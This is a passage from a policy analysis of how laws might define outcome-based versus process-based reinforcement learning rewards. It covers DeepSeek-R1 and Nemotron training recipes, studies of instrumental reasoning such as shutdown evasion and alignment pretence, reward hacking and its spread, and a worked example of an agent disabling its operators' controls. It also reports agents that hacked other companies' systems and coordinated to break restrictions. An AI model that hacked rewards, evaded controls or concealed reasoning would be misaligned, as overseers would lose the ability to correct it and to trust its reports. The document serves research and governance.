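A model could also learn any of several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks a high reward for the current episode from one that seeks reinforcement of each individual action, and from one that seeks deployment whatever its reward. A one-step horizon fits the second motive. But a model that seeks deployment might also choose actions that overseers approve of, and its training record could look the same. Farquhar and colleagues measured behaviour in the kinds of task they trained on, so their results cannot show which of these motives, if any,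 a model would carry into a new and longer task.

### Instrumental goals during reinforcement learning

Studies of instrumental goals come closer to measuring agency. Instrumental goals are aims that would help with almost any other aim, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked them in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* through the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages. The model first learned to imitate example responses, then trained on preferences between pairs of responses, and finally received reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics and programming, these rewards are usually based on the final result.

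Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A language-model judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental reasoning.

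| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning, % |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0 |
| After preference training | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,050 | 18.4 |
| Final model | 11.8 |

More than half of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The rate then peaked and fell to less than half of where it had started. Between the imitation stage and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 began to. The rate also fell in a version with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

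These results count against the simple claim that rewarding outcomes steadily makes a model more inclined to seek power, but they don't show much more than that. With 76 tasks, the 95% confidence interval at the peak runs from 34.2% to 57.9%. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55.3% of responses at the peak, compared with 88.2% for the final model. The benchmark measures what a model writes in response to a described scenario, so a model that concealed power-seeking reasoning would score well. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. If reinforcement learning made this reasoning model think at greater length, as it often does, some late copies may have been cut off before they reached a plan.

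Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on narrow, checkable tasks may focus a model on the reasoning those tasks reward, without creating the broad pressure to seek power that an open-ended environment might. This would fit the MONA results. A model solving a mathematics problem with a sound answer check has little to gain from controlling anything outside the solution, however long the credit horizon. But Alparslan and colleagues did not train versions with step-level rewards or shorter horizons, so they could not separate the effect of the reward's class from the effect of the tasks.

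### How reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A hack learned in one task would matter more if it made a model behave worse elsewhere. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trains models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. These involve rules that apply only in some contexts, misleading measures of success, access to the reward itself, and self-grading. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

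Evidence on whether such habits spread is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 invented coding answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding tests. The model scored 0% on the paper's main measure of broad misalignment, while models trained to write insecure code scored higher. On narrower measures, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to hack rewards became more likely to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model became less likely to. The GPT-4o model learned by imitating finished hacks, so its result shows what the content of a hack can teach a model, separately from any reward or horizon.

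In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a language model on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They rewarded the model for its payoff against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, including one in which a player divides money with a stranger.

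Limiting the credit horizon would probably not have prevented this. With typical payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the opponent always cooperates, defecting is best both in each round and over the whole game, so a one-step horizon would train the same behaviour. If the opponent instead responded to a defection by defecting in every later round, and mutual defection earned each player 1 point, always defecting would earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points over ten rounds and always cooperating would earn 30. A model trained with a long horizon would then learn to cooperate, while one that received credit only for the current round would still learn to defect.

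## How laws and legal proposals define what they regulate

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York, and the broadest AI bill in the US Congress, define what they cover by the computing power used in training, by what a system can do, or by the size of the company that built it. None of them classifies training by type of reward. The proposal closest to a rule about rewards is an academic one from 2024, which would ban certain agents that plan far ahead.

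### Training methods in current law

The EU's AI Act covers rewards indirectly. Its Annex XI lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, including their training methods, main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A developer might record that it rewards correct final answers in mathematics and a judge's marks for each step in coding, but this wouldn't change which duties apply to it. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in 2025 to help developers comply, includes the same item in its documentation form. The code also lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that developers of the most advanced models should consider when they assess risks, but it treats planning as a property of the finished model.

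The EU AI Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Act presumes a model has the "high impact capabilities" that qualify it for this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as its benchmark results, the size of its training data and its number of users.

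California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It mentions reinforcement learning only to clarify that the computing power used for it counts towards the total. Operations count the same whether the training rewards final answers or individual steps. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and focuses on large developers.

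Some bills address how AI agents are used after training. According to Common Dreams, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy AI agents. It would not restrict how developers train the agents.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. It defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a goal better over a long time horizon.

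The horizon matters because taking control from people is costly at first and pays off later. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will withhold all of it. Over H days, the agent can expect 0.9 × H. If it could remove the risk by spending ten days on disabling the operators' controls, it would earn H − 10. Disabling the controls pays only if H is more than 100 days. (The numbers are invented, but any fixed cost and any constant risk of losing the reward give a similar threshold.)

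Cohen and colleagues point out that this incentive applies to long-term planning agents, including those built without reinforcement learning. Their definition therefore depends on long-term planning, and a developer could not escape it by showing that it rewarded each step individually.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) gives two reasons for such doubts. An agent may recognise that it is being tested, or it may behave harmlessly until a date by which its developer will have deployed it. Cohen and colleagues would therefore call a system "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone has observed them. Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific measure of those resources they suggest.

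To help regulators enforce the ban, developers would report on the resources that could go into such an agent, especially large pretrained models. The reports would cover a model's training objectives, how the developer collected the data and how the model behaved in tests, but not its weights. Regulators would then learn what a model's training rewarded, which current US laws do not require developers to tell them.

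The definition could cover ordinary software and miss some planners. A delivery company's scheduling software may compare plans for the coming year, and only the resource threshold keeps it outside the ban. A developer who rewards correct answers to long problems may end up with a planner without having designed one. Richard Ngo's argument that even one-step approval can favour long-range planning makes it especially unclear what counts as "designed". A prosecutor would have to show either that the developer intended the planning or that a court should infer the design from the training objective.

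### A ban based on capabilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of how developers trained them. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Developers would also have to stop work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department has staff and rules in place. A private member's bill in the UK has a similar target, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law.

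Small changes in wording can change which systems a law covers. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. A definition that required systems to exceed human performance would exclude those that only match it.

The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even within a company, a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' first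 announcement also mentioned subverting shutdown commands.

In Reason magazine, Del Schlangen objects that these terms are unclear and cover systems that already exist. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The word "automate" is clearer, but the bill's sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw leading developers' current systems.

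The objection has some merit because the bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years and applies to reckless as well as intentional violations. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids. "Deceive humans" is at least as unclear as "greatly accelerate", since it could cover a program that bluffs at poker. A department with the power to set numerical thresholds could settle some of these questions, but only if the bill allowed it to narrow the list.

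The sponsors would probably not consider it a flaw that the bill reaches existing systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It also describes more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. Several companies had promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew its safeguards, but the sponsors argue that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance, and that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

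Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some advocates of regulation also oppose it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but rejects a permanent ban by one country alone.

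An advantage of a capability ban over a rule about rewards is that developers can't evade it by relabelling an outcome reward as a series of step rewards, because the trained system can still do the same things. The drawback is that developers can usually measure a capability only after training, so a company could finish a run before discovering that its system is illegal, or might never discover it if Cohen and colleagues are right about testing.

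### Limits on autonomous action

Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row on their own, regardless of how developers trained them. Training compute is a poor guide to what an agent can do when much of its ability comes from computation during use, called inference compute. Inference compute is also hard to measure, because several people may run copies of an agent at the same time, one run may reuse results stored by another, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use. Osogami prefers to count actions because the agent's own software can record them, whereas nobody can observe the full state of the world in which the agent acts.

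In the simplest version of the proposal, a regulator allows runs of 100 actions once runs of up to 99 have proved to have very low risk, because one more action should change little. After enough experience with 100, the regulator allows 101.

It is hard to say how much experience is enough when the concern is a catastrophe. Three million independent runs without a catastrophe would give 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a million runs. With one million runs, the bound would be about three in a million. Both calculations assume that future runs resemble past ones. That assumption fails for an agent that behaves well until a chosen date, which Osogami himself warns about.

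Actions also vary in size. An agent might type one letter, or it might issue one command that starts a program with thousands of further operations. Ten agents could each take 100 actions and pass notes to one another. A regulator would need to decide whether that counts as ten short sequences or one long one, and whether a person clicking "approve" restarts the count. Defining steps and episodes in training raises similar problems, but a mistake here has a different effect, because a limit on autonomous operation restricts what a planner can do after deployment and leaves the developer free to train one.

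### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, which would avoid most of these definitions. A law could apply to every company whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, is above a set amount. The paper compares this to financial services and insurance, where US law often regulates the firm because its products change quickly.

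Their main evidence against model-based thresholds comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

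Computing power is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or an experimental stage of training that failed to improve the model. They also ask whether, if a covered model produces a more efficient design, a new model built to that design should be covered too, even if its own training took little computation. Legislators could settle these questions in the law, but each answer would make the law more complex, and two states might choose different answers.

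They also warn that if lawmakers replaced training compute with a less familiar technical property, that property might be even harder to specify fully. This warning applies directly to reward type, which is one such property.

A law that covers companies based on their spending could still set requirements about training, such as disclosing how they compute rewards. Doubts about whether a signal is process-based would then affect what a company reports, but not whether the law applies or whether someone has committed a crime.

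A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that reinforcement learning can add much capability with relatively little computation, which is a problem for their own spending threshold as well as for compute thresholds. A company with a modest budget could take a powerful model whose weights are public and train it further. The final version of SB 1047 tried to cover part of this gap by setting a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for modified models.

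### What makes a legal definition work

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers things the law has no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses things the law is meant to cover. Most definitions are both to some degree. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses two versions of SB 1047 to show how drafters can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* enough computation to match the performance expected of a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The final version required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million.

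The May version would cover a later model that matches the 2024 standard with only 10^25 operations, but the final version would not, so the final version could become under-inclusive as training methods improve. The May version would also cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $20 million after computing has become cheaper, even if that model is unremarkable by then. The final version would exclude it.

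Courts have to resolve whatever a legal definition leaves open. A US statute on energy efficiency defined "small electric motor" without settling how powerful a small motor could be. The Department of Energy included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer have to defer to agencies in this way. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, but it should do so explicitly. A statute that used the phrase "outcome-based reward" without specifying the details would be open to the same kind of lawsuit.

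Training compute is appealing largely because it is easy to check. Developers can estimate it before training and measure it afterwards, whereas they need a finished model and a good test to measure a capability. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on such chains of proxies easily drift from their purpose. A type of reward would likewise be a proxy for the agency it is thought to produce.

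Developers also respond to definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some to adjust how they count computation so as to stay just below a threshold. Changing the count is easy, but actually using less computation has a drawback, usually a less capable model. A developer can sometimes relabel a reward without changing how the model is trained, because two programs that look different can train a model in the same way. Resistance to relabelling therefore matters more for a rule about rewards than for a compute threshold.

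The last criterion is ease of updating. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, so the government had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure became obsolete. For several years the controls were ineffective at best. US agencies can usually change a regulation faster than Congress can change a statute, but they must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. Agencies can skip these steps for good cause, and Congress can shorten them in advance.

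The five ways of defining what a law covers do well on different criteria:

| Basis of the definition | Can a developer apply it before training? | How could a regulator check it? | What could it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from an estimate | Computing records | Efficient models below the threshold |
| Capabilities | Usually not | Tests of the finished model | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
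| Design for long-term planning | Yes, if the design is clear | Code and training objectives | Planning that nobody designed |
| Length of autonomous action | Yes, by planning to limit each run | Logs of actions | Long plans split between short runs |
| Company spending | Yes | Accounts | Dangerous systems from small companies |

### Rules and standards

A law can set a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. Drivers can check whether they are obeying a speed limit by looking at the speedometer as they drive, but a limit of 50 may be too high in fog and needlessly low on an empty road. A standard adapts to both conditions, but drivers may not learn what it required until a court decides. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same choice for advanced AI and calls standards "principles".

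One example of a specific rule is a requirement to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is only an illustration, but it shows how a rule about training can fail. A developer could spend months rewarding a model for final results, add a short stage of human feedback at the end, and comply fully. If a better safety method appeared, developers would still have to use the old one.

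Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start mainly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and make the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. They explicitly assume, among other things, that many safety practices are at an early stage and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, which is easier to accept when the penalty is an order to change a training plan than when it is a prison sentence.

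Lawmakers can combine rules and standards. A statute might require developers to avoid training that is likely to produce long-range planning outside their control, while an agency publishes a list of training methods it will accept as compliant. Such a list, known as a safe harbour, gives cautious developers the certainty of a rule and leaves the standard in place for everyone else. Each entry on the list needs a definition precise enough to prevent abuse.

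### Substance over form

Courts have long dealt with taxpayers who arrange their affairs to fit a favourable label. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer owned a company that held valuable shares. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it within a week, which passed the shares to her. She sold them and claimed the lower tax that applied after a corporate reorganisation. Every step followed the wording of the statute, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the second company had no business purpose and existed only to pass on the shares.

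Courts developed the idea of substance over form into more specific tests. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can treat several formally separate steps as one transaction, for example if the parties planned them from the start as a single deal or if the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. Congress added a related test to the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

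The step transaction doctrine from tax law would fit a case where a developer divides one long episode into several short ones, or splits a single outcome reward into parts. A court could ignore the divisions and look at the whole. For some rewards, it could apply a stricter test than tax law has and ask whether two versions of the code would change the model in exactly the same way. Sullivan and Koller proved that GRPO and its step-level equivalent do.

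The test of purpose would work less well. The second company in *Gregory* did nothing useful apart from reducing tax, but step rewards often make training faster. A developer who adopted them to avoid a restriction on outcome rewards could therefore nearly always give a sound engineering reason. A court would have to judge the reward by its effect on training, and the developer would want to know in advance how that effect would be measured and how large it would have to be to change the reward's class.

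## Five candidate definitions applied to real training methods

A statute could draw the line between outcome-based and process-based rewards in at least five places. Each test fits into one sentence:

- Position: a reward is outcome-based if the training software gives it only after the last action of an episode.
- Label origin: a reward is outcome-based if any information used to compute it, or to train a model that computes it, came from the final result of an attempt, real or simulated.
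- Consequence: a reward is outcome-based if it depends on anything that happened, or that a simulation produced, after the action it grades.
- Horizon: a reward is outcome-based if it can reinforce text that the model wrote more than 2,000 tokens earlier.
- Behaviour: a reward is outcome-based if training with it raises the model's score on the regulator's test of long-range goal pursuit by more than five percentage points.

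The wording, the two thresholds and all the classifications below are this reference's own. The table applies the tests to one example of each hard case, on the assumption that attempts in the first two rows exceed 2,000 tokens and that a single puzzle move or a new task does not.

| Hard case | Position | Label origin | Consequence | Horizon | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step scorer trained on final answers, with later scores credited to earlier steps | Process | Outcome | Process | Outcome | Not measured |
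| Language-model judge that grades each action before seeing its result, with later grades credited to earlier actions | Process | Outcome if the judge learned from final answers | Process | Outcome | Not measured |
| Solver that grades each Sokoban move, with a one-move horizon | Process | Outcome | Outcome | Process | Solves more puzzles; wider effects not measured |
| Self-play task-setter rewarded for the solver's failures | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Process | Not measured |

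No row gets the same answer from every test. The label-origin and consequence tests give different answers for the step scorer because it was trained on the results of earlier attempts but grades a new step using only the text so far. The Sokoban solver fails both because it simulates the rest of the puzzle before grading a move. The horizon test allows the solver's reward, even though it is based on a whole plan, but restricts the judge's grades, which involve no results. The task-setter takes only one action, so its reward comes at the end of the episode but has a short horizon.

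Some self-play rewards are easier to classify. A reward for winning a long game is outcome-based under the first four tests. In a very short game, such as three-move poker, the horizon test could give a different result.

### Errors, records and relabelling

| Test | Records an auditor would need | How a developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Reward code, logs and episode boundaries | Pay the final reward in instalments |
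| Label origin | Labelling instructions, what annotators saw, and the training history of every model that grades | Buy grades from a company that does not disclose how it trained its judge |
| Consequence | The exact input to the grader, including anything it looked up | Replace the observed result with a forecast |
| Horizon | Discount factor, episode boundaries and the rule for assigning credit | Put a forecast of later results into an early reward |
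| Behaviour | Copies of the model from before and after training, and transcripts of the tests | Split training into stages that each stay below the limit |

The position test is the easiest to audit and the least useful. In one method from Uesato and colleagues, the policy writes 96 candidates for the next line of a solution. The software keeps the one that the process reward model scores highest, and the policy continues from there for up to 15 lines. They treat each line as its own episode, so every score comes at the end of an episode and the position test would wrongly call the method outcome-based. It would also wrongly call a coding reward process-based if the reward arrives whenever another test passes.

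Spreading a reward over an attempt also shows little sign of changing what training does. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents before and after training by whether they solved a task at least once in a given number of tries. The trained agents did better even as the number of tries grew, both when trained on final results alone and when trained with either of two methods that provide denser signals during the attempt. The comparison measures capability rather than agency, but it gives a regulator no reason to treat the two reward formats differently.

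The label-origin test can restrict graders that check reasoning well, such as TIPS, only because they learned from final answers. Read strictly, it would also cover almost any judge built from a recent reasoning model, since developers commonly train those models on final answers. But it would allow a human overseer who foresees that a hack will earn a high reward and approves the step that sets it up. The experimental evidence is mixed, since the MONA experiments tested two kinds of approval based on later results and only one brought reward hacking back.

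The consequence test addresses the worry about agency more directly, because a model has less incentive to control the consequences of its actions if its reward doesn't depend on them. But the test also counts rewards that depend on trivial consequences, such as whether code compiles or which page opens after a click. It misses rewards based on forecasts of consequences, including correct forecasts that a hack will succeed.

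The horizon has the best evidence of the five features because it is the only one that has been varied on its own in a controlled experiment. But that evidence comes from two-step language tasks and a small grid, and limiting the horizon doesn't stop a model from planning within one long step. A test based on the horizon would also restrict ordinary training on long mathematical proofs, where a model has little to gain from anything but a valid proof if the checker is sound.

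One training run can use rewards with different horizons. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains agents to retrieve evidence for their answers. It gives the evidence reward only to the turn that earned it, and the outcome reward to every turn in the attempt. In an invented example, if finding evidence earns 0.3 and the whole attempt earns 1, a turn that found evidence receives 1.3 and a turn that found nothing receives 1. The researchers chose the short horizon for the evidence reward to help training distinguish useful turns from useless ones. An auditor would have to classify each reward separately.

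A behaviour test measures agency most directly, but it could give different results at different times. A regulator using InstrumentalEval would have classified OLMo-3-7B-Think's reinforcement learning as outcome-based at step 200, after the model's instrumental reasoning had risen, and as process-based by the end of training, after it had fallen. A developer also couldn't apply a behaviour test before training, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently during it.

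### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model's training in enough detail to classify each part.

The company began with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning. An accuracy reward checked final answers, and a format reward of equal weight checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for this stage, outcome-based or process-based, because it had found that policies exploit them in large training runs. R1 itself took four more stages:

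1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, kept those with right answers and a readable format, had people and a language model rewrite them, and fine-tuned its base model on the results.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.
3. It sampled new solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It then fine-tuned the base model on these and about 200,000 other examples.
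4. It ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, learned reward models also graded helpfulness and safety.

Every reward in this recipe is a single number for a whole response, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. The position test therefore classes them all as outcome-based. So does the horizon test for any response much longer than 2,000 tokens, and DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 (65,536 late in R1-Zero's training). The label-origin and consequence tests do separate the parts:

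| Part | What it grades | Label origin | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, mathematics | Whether the answer matches a reference | Outcome | Process |
| Accuracy, programming | Whether the program passes tests | Outcome | Outcome |
| Format | Whether the reasoning is between the markers | Process | Process |
| Language consistency | Share of reasoning in the target language | Process | Process |
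| Helpfulness model | The final summary only | Outcome | Process |
| Safety model | The reasoning and the summary | Outcome on a strict reading | Process |
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | Mainly whether the answer is correct | Outcome, but not a reward | Not a reward |

The consequence test does not class the first row as outcome-based, although a check of the final answer is the standard example of an outcome reward. The software only compares the answer with a key. Nobody acts on the answer, and nothing that happens after the response affects the reward. Programming is different because the software runs the program. If the statute instead treated each line of a response as a separate action, every reward in the table would depend on later lines, and the test would class them all as outcome-based. The classification of most of the recipe therefore depends on how the statute defines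 "action".

DeepSeek kept the language-consistency reward because it makes reasoning easier for people to read, even though it slightly reduced performance in an experiment on a smaller model. The reward does not check whether the answer is right. A rule based on position or horizon would still restrict it along with the accuracy reward, which would discourage training that makes reasoning more legible.

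To produce training labels for the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, write its own answer and then compare pairs of responses with it. An auditor who saw only the finished reward model would not know how the labels were produced. DeepSeek found that training longer with this model's reward led to reward hacking, in which the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. The consequence test would have classed this reward as process-based.

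DeepSeek's results do not settle how R1 would be classified under the behaviour test. During R1-Zero's training, its success rate on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also wrote longer reasoning and used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. These are signs of more checking and revision within a response, but R1 couldn't use tools, and DeepSeek didn't test whether it pursued goals over many actions.

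To find out which reward caused a change in behaviour, a developer would have to repeat the training with each reward left out in turn. DeepSeek estimated the computing cost of training R1 at about $82,000, excluding R1-Zero and the data. Five such runs, one for each type of reward, would cost about $410,000 at the same prices. That is affordable for a model like R1, but it is five times the cost of the original run, and the rewards might affect behaviour only in combination.

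### An open model from 2026

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a more recent open model, Nemotron 3.5 Super. After fine-tuning and a general stage of reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained several specialist copies of the model, called teachers, and then trained one final model, the student, to imitate all of them.

The teachers' rewards are as varied as R1's. One teacher was trained on complete software, search and command-line tasks lasting up to two hours each. Another was trained mostly on science questions, and a language model checked its answers against the known ones. A third, trained to use image tools, was rewarded for correct results and penalised for duplicate or malformed tool calls. The position test would class nearly all of these rewards as outcome-based, and the label-origin test would make an exception for the tool-call penalty.

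According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the software teacher for an earlier model in the series worked on a problem for up to 200 turns and earned a reward only if its code passed hidden tests. That reward applied to the whole attempt, but the penalty for a malformed tool call applied only to the offending tokens.

The last stage is harder to classify. The student writes a response, and a teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of a token is

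log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39. No program checks the answer, and each token gets credit only for its own advantage.

This stage is process-based under the position, consequence and horizon tests, but the teachers learned what to prefer mainly from final results. Most teachers started from the same checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) as the student. At the start of this stage, the formula therefore has the same form as the implicit step score that Yuan and colleagues derived from outcome labels, with the teacher as the trained model and the student as the reference. Only a label-origin test that traces information through the teacher, or a test of the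 student's behaviour, would detect the influence of those final results.

DeepSeek also uses this method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous recipe with imitation of more than ten specialist teachers. A law that covered only the training of the released model would miss most of the outcome-based training behind both companies' models. To include that training, the law would have to cover teachers that a company never releases, including any it obtains from other companies.

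### Outcomes that enter outside the reward

Even a developer who rewards only human judgements of individual steps can let outcomes affect the final model through choices that don't appear in the reward, such as which model to keep or which problems to label. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of training for each method, including the one that graded single lines, and kept the model with the lowest rate of wrong final answers. They also collected human labels for their process reward model only on problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong.

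NVIDIA chose the checkpoint of its image-tool teacher partly by accuracy on the benchmarks it wanted to improve. A company could likewise design twenty step-based rewards, train a model with each, and keep the reward whose model solves the most problems. Every training run would use a process-based reward, but the company would have chosen which reward to keep based on final results.

Selecting among a few checkpoints is much weaker than rewarding every attempt. If the true scores of five checkpoints have a standard deviation of one percentage point, choosing the best gains about 1.2 points on average, and choosing the best of a hundred gains about 2.5. R1-Zero's training used rewards for more than five million responses. Selection becomes more powerful when a developer repeats it, starting each round with variations on the previous winner, and it is then a slow form of training on outcomes.

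Filtering the training data can have nearly the same effect as a reward. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and the developer fine-tunes it on the three with right answers. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would produce the same first update, except possibly for its size. Uesato and colleagues call this procedure reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek calls a similar step fine-tuning. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller public models on R1's roughly 800,000 examples without any reinforcement learning. A statute that mentioned only rewards would not cover these models, although correct final answers determined which reasoning examples they learned from.

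DeepSeek filtered solutions on more than their outcomes. For some problems, it used DeepSeek-V3 to judge correctness, with a prompt that required agreement with the reference in "both reasoning process and final conclusion". DeepSeek also removed solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. In Nemotron 3 Ultra's software training, NVIDIA used a different kind of filter that ignored attempts that ran out of turns or time. Those attempts would normally have counted as failures, so the filter changed what training discouraged.

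Uesato and colleagues anticipated the problem, writing that the procedure providing the data "often will not be fully described by code". An auditor would need a list of every run and reward the developer tried, including abandoned ones, and the results used to choose between them. The list would be hard to check for completeness, although records of computing use could reveal missing runs.

Forbidding all selection by results would make little sense, because developers should test whether a model works before release. A workable rule could treat filtering by final results as an outcome reward and require developers to disclose how they chose checkpoints and reward designs. The line between filtering and these choices would still be arbitrary, but it would roughly reflect how much information about outcomes each practice adds.

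### Combining the tests

The MONA experiments suggest how to combine the consequence and horizon tests. A rule could restrict training that fails either test or only training that fails both. For these small tasks, the horizon column shows whether a reward reinforces steps before the one it grades.

| Training | Reward depends on consequences? | Credit reaches earlier steps? | Multi-step hacking? |
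|---|---|---|---|
| Loan task, ordinary training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loan task, one-step horizon, monitor's score | No | No | No |
| Loan task, one-step horizon, frozen model's decision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Box-pushing puzzle, one-move horizon, calculated approval | Yes | No | No |

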